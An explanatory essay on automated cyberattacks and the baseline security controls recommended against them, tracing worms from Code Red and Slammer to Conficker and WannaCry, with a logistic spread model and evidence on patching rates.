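# Automated cyberattacks and baseline security controls, from internet worms to AI

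## Automation waves, baseline controls and how to compare them

An automated cyberattack uses software to do work that a person would otherwise do by hand, such as looking for weak machines, guessing passwords or breaking in. A person can try a few targets in a day, while a program can try every address on the internet and do it again the next day with almost no extra effort. Since 2001 attackers have automated one kind of attack after another. Early on they used worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, and botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under one operator's control. Later they automated the large-scale testing of stolen passwords and used ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2025 and 2026 attackers used AI systems for parts of the work.

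Over the same years, security agencies have given organisations much the same short list of advice: install updates, use a firewall, protect passwords and keep backups. These basics are still the best way to repel many "commodity" (mass-produced) attacks, though not necessarily all of them, according to *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026), part of the annual review of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Whether the advice also holds against AI-driven attacks is easier to judge by comparing them with earlier waves, which were also new in their day.

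### The words for attack and defence

An accounting firm might have ten laptops, a server that holds its clients' files, and a website. All of these run software, and software contains flaws, which are mistakes that let an outsider make a machine do something its owner did not intend. Code that uses a flaw in this way is called an exploit. When the software's maker learns of a flaw, it writes a fix, called a patch, and offers it to customers. The firm is safe from that exploit only after someone has installed the patch on every affected machine, which takes more work the more machines it has.

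Attackers can also study a patch to work out which flaw it repairs, so its release starts a race between them and the firms that need to install it. The time to exploit is the number of days from the patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw, and it is negative if the attack came first. A flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has released a patch is called a zero-day, and patching cannot protect a firm against it until the patch appears.

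A firewall is a device or program that filters network traffic. With sensible settings, it blocks connections that outsiders try to open to the firm's machines, except the few the firm needs, such as visits to its website. This makes an unpatched flaw in the file server much harder to reach from outside.

Password reuse lets attackers in without exploiting a software flaw. If the firm's bookkeeper uses one password for both work email and an online shoe shop, anyone who steals it from the shop can log in to the email. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone app, so the stolen password alone is not enough. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), the rulebook for a British certification scheme, ranks codes sent by text message below the alternatives but far above having no second proof.

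Other protections matter mainly after an attacker has got in. Least privilege means giving each account access only to what its user needs for the job. The NCSC gives the example of an invented employee who opens a malicious attachment while logged in as an administrator. The ransomware gains the administrator's rights and encrypts far more than it could have from an ordinary account. Network segmentation means dividing a network into parts with firewalls or similar barriers, so that an intruder on a receptionist's laptop cannot simply move on to the file server. Moving between systems like this is called lateral movement, and the time between an attacker first gaining access and starting to move laterally is called the breakout time.

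A backup is a copy of the data kept in another place. It lets a firm reopen after an attack, but only if the intruder can't reach it, which is one good reason to follow the NCSC's advice to unplug a backup drive when no backup is running. Backups don't keep intruders out, and they don't help against a thief who copies clients' tax records and threatens to publish them.

### A baseline that moves

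An **automation wave** is a period in which one kind of attack, or one stage of it, becomes easy to repeat against very many targets. A **baseline control** is a basic protection that governments or widely followed bodies told every organisation to have at the time.

The demanding part of that definition is "every organisation", since banks and armies have long had protections that a florist doesn't need. The overview page of the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* describes the scheme as the minimum standard that the government recommends for organisations of all sizes. Similarly, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, marks 56 of the 153 safeguards in version 8 of its controls as the minimum for all enterprises, enough to help a firm with little expertise against general, untargeted attacks. The other 97 are for organisations with more complicated systems or more to lose.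 CIS used to call its minimum "basic cyber hygiene" but changed "basic" to "essential" because, as its *What's in a Name?* explains, some people had mistaken "basic" for "easy".

The early lists were meant to show administrators which flaws to fix first. In February 2000, after a wave of attacks that flooded websites with traffic, thirty internet experts met President Clinton. One result was a project in which 42 people agreed on the ten groups of flaws that attackers exploited most. *How To Eliminate The Ten Most Critical Internet Security Threats* (2000), published by the SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, explains that the list was short because system administrators reported that they did not know which of more than 500 potential problems were the most dangerous and were too busy to correct them all.

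Sixteen months later, SANS and the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center replaced the list of ten with *The Twenty Most Critical Internet Security Vulnerabilities* (2001). The emphasis moved from flaws in particular programs towards routine system maintenance. As eWeek's *Users Take Heat in Security Vulnerability List* noted, weak passwords had ranked eighth in 2000 and now ranked second among the general problems, behind default software installations and ahead of neglected backups, both of which were new to the list.

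The FBI centre also recommended seven simple measures to ordinary computer users, which HITBSecNews' *The FBI Top 20 Flaws Exploited by Internet Hackers* (2001) printed beside the list. They included a different password for every account, daily backups of critical data, virus protection, a firewall and regular patches. By the following June, ADTmag's *Seven security basics* (2002) presented seven such practices as "the absolute minimum for a secure network". The Internet Security Alliance's *Common Sense Guide for Small Businesses* (2004) recommended antivirus programs, firewalls, backups and software updates to the smallest firms.

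| Date | List | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | SANS Top Ten | Patches for the most exploited flaws, closed ports at the firewall, no default or weak passwords |
| October 2001 | SANS/FBI Top 20, with the FBI centre's seven measures | Safer installations, strong and separate passwords, daily backups, virus protection, firewall, patches |
| April 2013 | Australia's Top 4, mandatory for government agencies | Patches for applications and for operating systems, limits on administrator rights, approved programs only |
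| June 2014 | UK Cyber Essentials | Firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control, malware protection |
| February 2017 | Australia's Essential Eight | The Top 4 plus MFA, regular backups, limits on Microsoft Office macros (small programs inside documents), and safer settings in everyday applications |
| May 2021 | CIS Controls, version 8 | 18 controls, with 56 safeguards as the minimum for everyone |
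| October 2026 | ASD Essentials (Australia) | Separate chapters for office IT, industrial systems and cloud services |

The CIS Controls date from 2008 and, according to CIS's history of them, were first nicknamed the "SANS Top 20". They are easily confused with the SANS Top 20 of 2001, which listed vulnerabilities to fix rather than protections to put in place.

The Australian lists come from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also advises on cyber security. It drew the Top 4 from a list of 35 strategies and said that those four alone could mitigate at least 85% of intrusion techniques, as OpenGov Asia reported. Four years later, it expanded the Top 4 to eight strategies. ASD's *Essential Eight explained* (2017) limits its scope to internet-connected IT networks. Australian Government Architecture's *Essential Eight* page recommends the eight "as a baseline"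 but warns that no set of strategies is guaranteed to stop every threat.

By 2026 the Essential Eight had also become dated. The Australian Signals Directorate announced their replacement in *ASD Essentials* on 15 October, and the two run side by side during a transition period. Tarre (2026), in *Australia replaces Essential Eight with new Essentials*, attributes the change to growing concern that the eight no longer matched current technology such as cloud services.

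Advice on some controls has changed considerably. MFA is absent from the twenty headings and the seven measures of 2001 and from Australia's Top 4, but it is in the Essential Eight, and the NCSC now requires it for every login to a cloud service. In 2000 the SANS Institute told administrators to force passwords to expire, whereas the NCSC now tells firms not to enforce regular expiry. Patching has been on every list, but the British rule now requires certified firms to install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days of release. Current advice on backups differs between the two countries. Australia includes them in its Essential Eight, while the NCSC "highly" recommends them but does not require them.

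A control counts as baseline for a given wave only if the guidance of that time already included it. This avoids judging companies by later standards. In 2002, for example, a company whose staff used one password everywhere had neglected the basics, because separate passwords had been official advice since autumn 2001. A company that lost an account that year for lack of MFA had not neglected them, because MFA was not yet part of the guidance.

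### Available and in use

Whether a control existed and whether people used it are separate questions that need separate evidence. The SANS experts cited a mid-1999 survey in which about half of the internet's name servers, the machines that translate web addresses into numerical ones, ran vulnerable versions of the most common name server program. The remedy was to install a newer version.

When the Top 20 came out two years later, SANS director Alan Paller told reporters, "All are old vulnerabilities". eWeek's *FBIs Top 20 Security Vulnerabilities Look Familiar* (2001) blamed overstretched administrators for the unpatched holes. Government Executive's *Report details biggest threats to computer networks* (2001) reported that software companies often had free patches for them and that attackers counted on people not installing them.

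The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the right protection did not exist, someone has to invent it, but if it existed and half the machines lacked it, a better invention may also go unused. In that case it is more useful to ask what the protection costs, how much staff time it takes and who has to remember to do what.

Use of the controls is harder to measure than their existence. British certificates give a partial count. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports 37,298 ordinary certificates and 11,950 of the stricter, independently audited "Plus" certificates for the year to March 2025, up 19% in total on the year before. That is a small number for a country with well over a million employers, though a firm can apply all five controls without buying a certificate. The government evidently sees price as part of the problem. In November 2026 the Department for Digital,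 Culture, Media and Sport's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announced a 75% discount for small and medium-sized firms.

### Four ways a wave can turn out

A wave counts as absorbed if an identifiable control reduced its harm to a low level. Under this definition, four verdicts are possible.

- *Absorbed by an existing control that people came to apply.* The protection was already in the baseline. Organisations took it up, and harm fell as they did so.
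- *Absorbed once that control became default-on.* The protection existed, but most people left it alone until the maker switched it on in the product, so that nobody had to choose it.
- *Absorbed only by a new or outside control.* The baseline of the day was not enough even for those who followed it, or too few ever would. Harm fell after someone invented a new protection, or after someone other than the victims stepped in, for example by seizing the attackers' servers, filtering traffic or passing a law on device makers.
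- *Not absorbed.* Harm stayed high, or it fell for reasons that nobody can trace to a control.

Default-on protection is judged separately here because it doesn't rely on users to turn it on, the step at which much security advice fails. Defaults can also weaken security. In 2001 SANS and the FBI ranked default installations first among the general dangers because they left unneeded services running that owners didn't know about. The NCSC still warns about factory settings, but it also notes that most desktop and laptop systems now come with a firewall and most modern products have built-in malware protection.

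The condition about a nameable control excludes declines that have other causes. Attacks may drop at once because police arrest the few people behind most of them, but the method is as cheap as before for the next attacker. Attackers may also switch to something more profitable. If ten gangs stop stealing card numbers and start demanding ransoms, card theft falls but the public is no safer. A control is a more convincing cause if the fall began when its use spread, if machines that had it suffered less than similar machines without it, and if the same attackers did not soon reappear with another method. Few waves have all three kinds of evidence.

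### Difference in kind and difference in degree

A new attack is a **difference in degree** if it is faster, cheaper or more frequent than earlier ones, but the same controls, fully applied, still stop it. Suppose a program tries stolen passwords on the accounting firm's email. Last year's version made a thousand attempts a day, and this year's makes a million, with an AI system choosing the guesses. Every account at the firm has MFA, so all the attempts fail, as they did last year. A neighbouring firm without MFA is in far more danger than a year ago, but the difference is still one of degree because MFA would stop both versions.

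A **difference in kind** is an attack that succeeds even though the victim has fully and promptly applied a baseline control that would have stopped earlier attacks of its type. Suppose the accounting firm installs every patch on the day it appears, and mass attacks have until now relied on flaws that already had a patch. A new program then inspects each target's software, finds a flaw that nobody has reported, and gets into ten thousand firms in a week. The accountants lose their files despite doing everything the guidance required, in a type of attack that patching used to stop.

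The words "of its type" matter because skilled intruders with a zero-day could always get into a fully patched machine, so a single such break-in by an AI system would be nothing new. A fair comparison matches mass attacks with mass attacks, or one patient intruder with another.

"Promptly" is harder to judge. If attackers begin to exploit a flaw three days after the patch is released, and a firm planned to install it on day ten, well within the NCSC's 14-day deadline, the definition makes this a difference in degree, because the patch would have stopped the attack had the firm installed it on the first day. Yet the NCSC chose 14 days partly because a shorter period "may not be practical", and a control that works only at a speed few organisations can reach will protect few of them. A verdict on the wave therefore has to record both that the control was effective and that the deadline was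 too long to prevent the attack.

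## Internet worms of 2001 to 2004

A worm automates an entire break-in, including the search for the next victim, so its author has nothing more to do after releasing it. The first worm to cause widespread disruption on the internet appeared on 2 November 1988 and is now called the Morris worm, after its author, Robert Morris. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly in universities and research centres. The worm infected up to 6,000 of them within hours, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress. It got in through two software flaws and weak passwords, and university experts cleared it from most sites within two days. The auditors noted that software makers were sometimes slow to fix flaws, and that sites did not always install the fixes they received. Agencies set up computer emergency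 response centres after the attack.

### Code Red and Nimda

On 18 June 2001 the security firm eEye disclosed a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's program for running websites. The first worm to exploit it, Code Red, appeared on 12 July, according to CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic. Code Red infected only servers without the patch for the flaw, and at first it spread slowly. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) attribute the slow spread to a programming mistake that made every copy work through the same lists of addresses, so new copies wasted time on machines that earlier ones had already tried.

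On 19 July someone released a corrected version of the worm. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that it infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Its author had programmed it to flood the White House website with traffic and to stop spreading at midnight, Greenwich time. It stopped on schedule, but by then it had already found most of the servers it could infect.

By the time Code Red spread widely, the flaw it exploited had been public for 31 days. Patching had been official advice since at least the SANS list of June 2000, so the worm spread because administrators had not applied a baseline control that worked.

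Code Red II, released on 4 August 2001, was a different program from Code Red but used the same flaw. It left a backdoor on each server and mostly tried addresses close to its own, so once it had passed a company's firewall it could spread quickly through the internal network. Nimda appeared on 18 September and had at least five ways of spreading. It attacked web servers directly, mailed itself to addresses it found on infected machines, copied itself into shared folders, planted itself in web pages, and used the backdoors that Code Red II had left.

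Nimda was harder for the defences of the time to stop. Many firewalls let email through and relied on the mail server to remove anything dangerous. Staniford and his co-authors point out that mail servers often recognised malicious attachments by comparing them with known examples, which does not work in the first minutes or hours of an outbreak. An office whose firewall blocked every connection from outside could therefore still be infected with Nimda through email.

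### A model of the spread

Staniford and colleagues used Code Red to build a simple model of a worm that picks its targets at random. N is the number of vulnerable machines on the internet and *a* is the share of them infected at time *t*, so N*a* machines are infected. K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start, when almost all of them are still clean.

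Later, some of the machines it finds already have the worm. Only a share (1 − *a*) is still clean, so each infected machine now gains K(1 − *a*) new victims per hour. Over a short time d*t*, the number of new infections is the number of infected machines, times the victims each one gains per hour, times the length of the interval:

N d*a* = (N*a*) × K(1 − *a*) × d*t*

Dividing both sides by N and by d*t* gives

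d*a*/d*t* = K*a*(1 − *a*)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in a population where anyone can infect anyone. While *a* is small, the factor (1 − *a*) is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 / K, or about 0.69 / K. As *a* nears 1, the worm runs out of victims and growth stops. The solution is

*a* = e^(K(*t* − T)) / (1 + e^(K(*t* − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. The model leaves out a good deal. It treats all machines as equally fast, ignores firewalls, and assumes that nobody patches anything during the outbreak.

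The worm's initial growth rate, K, depends on the number of vulnerable machines, N, so the model can be used to measure patching. These worms searched for targets among the 2^32 possible IPv4 addresses, about 4.3 billion. If each copy tries *s* addresses per hour, a share N / 2^32 of its attempts hits a vulnerable machine, so K = *s*N / 2^32. When owners patch half of the vulnerable machines, K falls by half. An observer who knows *s* can therefore use the worm's growth rate to estimate how many machines remain vulnerable.

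Code Red allowed that comparison because it started spreading again on 1 August. Staniford and his co-authors fitted the curve to the web traffic that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and estimated K at 1.8 per hour for 19 July and about 0.7 for 1 August. The code was the same, so the difference had to come from the number of targets. From the ratio of the two values, 0.39, they concluded that people had fixed slightly more than half of the servers in the 11 days between the outbreaks.

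That inference assumes that nothing else had changed. Some owners may have switched servers off or put them behind a firewall, which would also lower K. One participant in the thread *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, on a mailing list for network operators, wrote shortly before 1 August that a CAIDA survey suggested a patch rate "as slow as we feared". The two readings are compatible, because patching was slow if nearly half of the servers were still vulnerable six weeks after the flaw became public and after a worm that had made headlines.

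### Slammer, and what patching buys

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 Greenwich time on Saturday, 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's database software, for which a patch had been available since July 2002. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all.

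Code Red took about 37 minutes to double, by the same researchers' figures. The fitted K of 1.8 would make it 23 minutes, so the absolute speed is less certain than the comparison between the two dates in 2001. Slammer spread faster mostly because of how it searched for targets. Code Red had to contact a machine and wait for an answer before it could attack. Slammer fitted into a single small packet that it could send without waiting, so only the speed of the internet connection limited it.

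With K = 1.8 per hour and 359,000 machines, the formula for K implies that each copy of Code Red scanned about six addresses per second. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a journal article by the same team, gives an early average of about 4,000 per second for each copy of Slammer. At that rate, with 75,000 vulnerable machines, the number of infections would double about every ten seconds, close to the measured 8.5.

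Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone overloaded networks. The article lists cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and trouble with data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

The measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives the worm an initial growth rate K of ln 2 / 8.5, or about 0.082 per second. If the vulnerable population N consisted of the 75,000 infected machines and the worm started on one of them, half would have been infected after ln(N − 1) / K, which is 11.2 / 0.082 seconds, or about 2.3 minutes. If the owners of 90% of these machines had installed the patch in the six months they had, both N and K would have been a tenth as large.

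| Share of the 75,000 patched | Machines left to infect | Early doubling time | Time to infect half of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 50% | 37,500 | 17 seconds | 4.3 minutes |
| 90% | 7,500 | 85 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 750 | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |

These figures don't account for bandwidth limits. The real worm clogged parts of the network after about three minutes and slowed itself down, so it took longer to finish than the model predicts.

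Patching greatly reduces the number of victims but gives the owners of unpatched machines little extra time to react. If 90% of the vulnerable machines had been patched, 67,500 would have escaped Slammer, and the owners of the other 7,500 would have had about sixteen more minutes. The worm struck on a Saturday, half an hour after midnight on the American east coast. Many sites began to block its traffic within an hour. Moore and colleagues found that this relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Even with 90% of machines patched, blocking the traffic after an hour would have been too late to stop the worm.

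The delay starts to matter only at 99%. In the model, the worm would have infected about 18 machines after an hour, and filters could have stopped most of the remaining infections. But people noticed Slammer because 75,000 machines were flooding the internet, and they would hardly have noticed 18 so quickly. Moore and his colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic, since no administrator could respond in time.

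Few outsiders had a legitimate reason to reach the part of the database software that Slammer attacked, so a firewall with sensible settings would have blocked such connections before the worm existed. Nobody would have had to react to the outbreak. Firewalls did not help against Code Red, which targeted public web servers that had to accept connections from strangers.

### How quickly administrators patched

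The model takes the number of unpatched machines as given. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, measured how that number changes after a flaw becomes public. On 30 July 2002 the developers of OpenSSL, a free program library that encrypts web traffic, announced a flaw that allowed an attacker to take over a web server, and released the fix the same day. Rescorla had advance warning and had assembled a list of servers through Google searches. He then tested 891 of them repeatedly, sending a harmless, slightly overlong message to check whether the fix was in place.

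After one week, 23% of the servers were fixed. After two weeks the share was less than a third, and then it almost stopped rising. These administrators could be expected to patch faster than average, because they had chosen security software and most of them ran Unix systems, which had a reputation for experienced staff. The main suppliers of those systems also had updates ready within two days.

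On 13 September, 45 days after the announcement, a worm called Slapper began to exploit the flaw. Almost 60% of the servers were still vulnerable. The worm prompted another round of patching, which also levelled off, and Rescorla projected that about 32% of the servers would remain vulnerable. He inferred that administrators fell into three groups of roughly equal size: those who patch when they hear of a flaw, those who wait until someone attacks it, and those who do nothing.

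Administrators have some reason to wait before installing a patch, because a patch can break things. The first OpenSSL fix contained a weakness that let attackers crash a server, and the developers had to replace it within ten days. Most administrators who had installed the first version did not install the second, and four weeks after the original announcement, fewer than 5% of the servers were running it. An easier remedy was to change one line in a settings file, which would have closed the hole without any new software, but only about five of the 891 servers consistently showed signs of this change. Rescorla suspected that people did not know about it, since more than 90% of suppliers' notices left out the fact it depended on.

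Vulnerability rates depended heavily on who ran the server. Four weeks after the announcement, 71% of servers on networks with one to four machines in the sample were vulnerable, against 15% at Verio, a large hosting company. Another hosting company, Alabanza, waited until the worm appeared to fix its servers, then fixed them all, protecting dozens of customers with one decision.

The study covered one flaw and a modest sample, and Rescorla warned against firm conclusions. The pattern matches what happened with Code Red a year earlier, when a large share of owners patched only after an attack. It also shows why Slammer was so damaging. Waiting for an attack was a workable policy against Slapper, because an administrator who heard about the worm that day might still have had time to act. Slammer finished spreading in ten minutes, so administrators who waited had no time to respond.

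### Blaster and the firewall that was off

Blaster, which appeared on 11 August 2003, brought the problem from servers to ordinary office and home computers by attacking Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had released the patch 26 days earlier, on 16 July. *Win32/Blaster*, Braverman's case study from inside Microsoft, reports that the worm spread to more computers than any earlier malicious software.

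Windows XP already included a firewall that could have blocked the Blaster worm, but users had to turn it on. Internet News' *Blaster Worm Still Active; Removal Tool Released* reported that, five months after the outbreak, Microsoft was still urging home users to do so. The firewall and the patch were both free, and official advice at the time recommended both, but people with no security training had to know about them and act.

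In 2003 Microsoft began to issue patches on one scheduled day a month, which administrators could plan for. It did so explicitly in response to the worms, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report by Halstead and Righetti (2026) for GovAI, a research organisation.

In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a large free update to Windows XP. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2*, a US government notice from that month, describes a firewall "enabled in almost all configurations", safer handling of email attachments, and memory protection that makes it harder for an attacker to run code on the machine. The notice also warned that the changes might stop some programs from working, as stricter defaults often do.

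The third change was a push for automatic updates. Halstead and Righetti write that these became the default for Windows XP in 2004 and that the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. However, the government notice only recommended that users enable automatic updates, and in 2005 a Microsoft manager spoke of encouraging customers to turn them on during installation. The firewall was therefore on by default, whereas automatic updating was a choice that Microsoft pressed on users when they were most likely to agree.

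Some evidence on the effect comes from a clean-up program that Microsoft distributed every month. In 2005, two years after the outbreak, the program was removing between 500 and 800 copies of Blaster a day. Naraine (2005), in *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, reported that 79% of the removals were on the original release of Windows XP and 21% were on machines with the first service pack. Machines with Service Pack 2 had almost no infections. The figures for Sasser, a similar worm of spring 2004, showed the same pattern.

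The contrast is strong, but it does not isolate the firewall's effect, because Service Pack 2 also contained all earlier patches, including the one against Blaster. The percentages are shares of removals and cannot be converted into infection rates without the number of machines on each version. People who install a large update may also be more careful in other ways. Still, the figures show that the machines carrying Blaster in 2005 were overwhelmingly those without the new defaults. Some were infected repeatedly, because reinstalling Windows from the original disc removed the patch while the worm was still spreading.

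Service Pack 2 was released after the Blaster and Sasser outbreaks, so it did not cause them to subside. According to *Sasser* (Naraine, 2005), Microsoft said that recovery took 38 days for Blaster and five for Sasser. The company attributed the faster recovery to preparation, including a response plan, instructions published within hours, and a removal program.

### Email worms

Most of the large worms of these years spread as email attachments that a person had to open, not by exploiting a network connection. According to figures that Halstead and Righetti collected, ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million systems this way in 2000, more than a hundred times as many as Code Red. A firewall lets such mail through, and a patch is of little use when the user runs the program willingly.

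The baseline control against these worms was virus protection, which was on the FBI centre's list in 2001. Scanners that look for known examples miss new ones, a weakness that Nimda had already exposed in mail servers. After 2003, mail companies began filtering messages for their users. Microsoft introduced its SmartScreen filter in 2003 and said in 2004 that it caught more than 90% of unwanted mail. Google now reports more than 99.9% for its own filter. Both figures come from the companies and describe spam in general, so they are only indirect evidence about worms. Still, the filters did not depend on the recipient, who had been the weak point.

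### Why the large worms became rare

Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017, using a dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen of them appeared before 2005.

| Worm | Year | Main route | Systems infected | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | 1999 | Email | 100,000 | Accident or broad destruction |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Email | 50 million | Destruction or showing off |
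| Klez | 2001 | Email | 7 million | Unknown |
| Code Red | 2001 | Network | 360,000 | Destruction |
| Nimda | 2001 | Network and email | Over 1.3 million | Unknown |
| SirCam | 2001 | Email | 2.3 million | Unknown |
| SoBig | 2003 | Email | Over 1 million | Possibly money |
| Slammer | 2003 | Network | Over 75,000 | Unknown |
| Swen | 2003 | Email | 1.5 million | Unknown |
| Mimail | 2003 | Email | 21,000 | Money |
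| Yaha | 2003 | Email | Unknown | Damage to chosen targets |
| MyDoom | 2004 | Email | 500,000 | Chosen targets, possibly money |
| Sasser | 2004 | Network | 500,000 to 1 million | Destruction or showing off |

The other four are the Storm Worm of 2007, Conficker in 2008, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017.

The dataset includes only worms publicly claimed to have caused more than $800 million in damage, and those claims are unreliable. It gives $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom. MyDoom's figure comes to more than $130,000 per infected machine, though the worm mainly clogged networks and took control of computers. Neither Halstead and Righetti nor Johansmeyer himself believes these totals. The totals have no stated method, and many come from news sites, company blogs and consultancies, some of which had an interest in large numbers. The list also omits Blaster, which Microsoft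 said had spread further than anything before it.

Halstead and Righetti argue that the exaggeration has no obvious reason to grow or shrink over time, so the trend is weak evidence of a real decline. The table is more useful as a count of events. It lists thirteen worms in six years and only four in the next thirteen years, a fall too sharp to be luck. The cause is harder to establish, and people in the industry were already arguing about it in May 2005, a year after Sasser.

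In Naraine's article from that month, Debby Fry Wilson of Microsoft credited the lull to the default firewall, better awareness of antivirus software, and automatic updates, which by then reached 200 million customers. Marc Maiffret, whose firm eEye had found the Code Red flaw, gave Microsoft no credit. He argued that worms are bad for criminals because each outbreak frightens people into patching the holes that criminals want to keep using, and he thought nobody had bothered to write a big one. Naraine also noted that Microsoft had issued 32 critical bulletins since Sasser for flaws that an attacker could exploit without any action by the user, so worm writers still had flaws to use.

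The argument could not have been settled at that point. Maiffret counted about five major worms in five years. At that rate, a year without one is unremarkable, and if worms arrive at random, it happens more than a third of the time. Another worm, Zotob, did follow in August 2005. But *MS08-067*, a later comparison by Mador, Childs and Misner of Microsoft's responses to such incidents, lists nothing between Zotob and Conficker, which appeared more than three years later.

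The longer record supports part of each explanation. Maiffret was right that motives were changing. Only one of the thirteen worms up to 2004, Mimail, was clearly meant to earn money, compared with three of the four later worms. SoBig and MyDoom are possible earlier cases. Other attacks did not fade with the worms. One analyst in the same article said that spyware, malicious email and identity theft had not eased.

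A preference for quiet, profitable crime explains what criminals did, but not why vandals stopped releasing worms. Someone who releases a worm to show off does not mind if the victims patch afterwards, and the publicity is part of the reward. The better explanation for vandals is that worms became harder to write, or that the risk of prosecution put them off. Halstead and Righetti favour the rising difficulty. They cite estimates that the average effort behind a piece of malicious software grew from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018, and that ILOVEYOU took one person about two weeks. The average is an imperfect measure of how good defences had become, because it also rose as professionals built more elaborate products. Later worms provide stronger evidence. WannaCry and NotPetya appeared only after someone leaked powerful exploits developed by the US National Security Agency,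 which suggests that the ordinary flaws in those monthly bulletins were no longer enough.

The Windows firewall, once it was on by default, probably did the most to stop network worms on personal computers, and automatic updates did much of the rest. Outbreaks fell after these protections spread, and machines that had them suffered much less than machines that did not. The evidence for email worms is thinner, but the control that most plausibly reduced them was filtering by mail providers. No comparable change in defaults explains the decline of worms that attacked public servers, such as Code Red and Slapper. These servers must accept connections from strangers, so they depend on patching, and Rescorla's measurements give little reason to think that their owners had become quick to patch.

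## The later worms Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya

The default Windows firewall protected machines much less from others in the same organisation than from those on the internet. Office machines share files and printers, so their firewalls have to accept connections from other office machines, and a worm that infects one can try to infect the rest. Conficker in 2008 and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017 all attacked the part of Windows that handles this sharing. Microsoft had released a patch before each worm appeared, but large organisations usually decide for themselves when to install updates, and many had not installed the relevant patch.

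### Conficker

Microsoft released its patch on 23 October 2008, ahead of the monthly schedule, because attackers were already using the flaw. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study by The Rendon Group for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that security specialists meeting near Washington that week thought it was the first Windows flaw in several years that a worm could use. This fits the view that such flaws had become scarce since 2004.

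Conficker appeared on 21 November, 29 days after the patch. In January 2009 the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched. The first version mainly targeted machines on the same internal network, so it spread quickly through companies that were slow to patch. A second version, released on 29 December, could also spread without the flaw, by trying obvious passwords such as "123456" on shared folders and by copying itself to USB sticks. A company that had cleaned its whole network could then be reinfected by an employee's USB stick.

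Machines infected with Conficker looked for new instructions at 250 web addresses, which a formula changed every day. Researchers worked out the formula, and a coalition of Microsoft, security firms, academics and the registries that sell web addresses began to register or block each day's list in advance. In early 2009 the worm's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, of which each machine tried 500. The coalition now had to block all 50,000, because a single missed address would have let the author reach about 1% of the infected machines per day. This version could also pass updates directly from machine to machine. According to the *Conficker summary review* (2010) by ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, the containment lasted nearly a year.

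Members of the coalition told the Rendon Group that they had kept the author from controlling the infected machines. The only known use of the machines came in April 2009, when some of them installed a fake antivirus product and a program for sending spam. The coalition's main failure was in cleaning the machines, and a year after the outbreak between five and thirteen million computers still carried the first two versions. Blocking the addresses, an outside control, probably kept the harm low, but the author may also have been wary of the publicity or never have planned anything worse.

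### Two worms from one leak

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had found another flaw in Windows file sharing and written an exploit for it, called EternalBlue. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other NSA exploits. WannaCry began on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, and NotPetya on 27 June, 105 days after it.

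Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment. They estimate that an exploit of this quality costs between $100,000 and $10 million to develop, and they consider it the hardest part of building a destructive worm. The leak removed that cost, and they attribute the two worms that followed within three months to states, WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. Individual hackers, who had released worms freely before 2005, produced nothing comparable with the same tools. One reason may be lack of time, since Halstead and Righetti think patching would have made such a worm ineffective about three months after the leak.

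### WannaCry in the health service

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom. It also searched the internet and the local network for other machines with the flaw and infected them without anyone opening a file.

WannaCry's best-documented victim is the National Health Service (NHS) in England, thanks to the *Investigation* (2018) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. The worm affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the local bodies that run English hospitals and related services and look after their own computers. It infected 34 and locked their staff out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption without infection, in many cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 family doctors' practices.

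Hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, and none paid the ransom.

Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching, played only a small part in the WannaCry outbreak. It ran on about 5% of NHS machines, some of them built into equipment such as MRI scanners that trusts could not update themselves. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. Windows 7 also accounted for most infections elsewhere. The security firm Kaspersky found that 98% of affected computers ran it and fewer than 0.1% ran XP, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. XP machines crashed or stayed uninfected when another security firm, Kryptos Logic, tried to infect them over a network.

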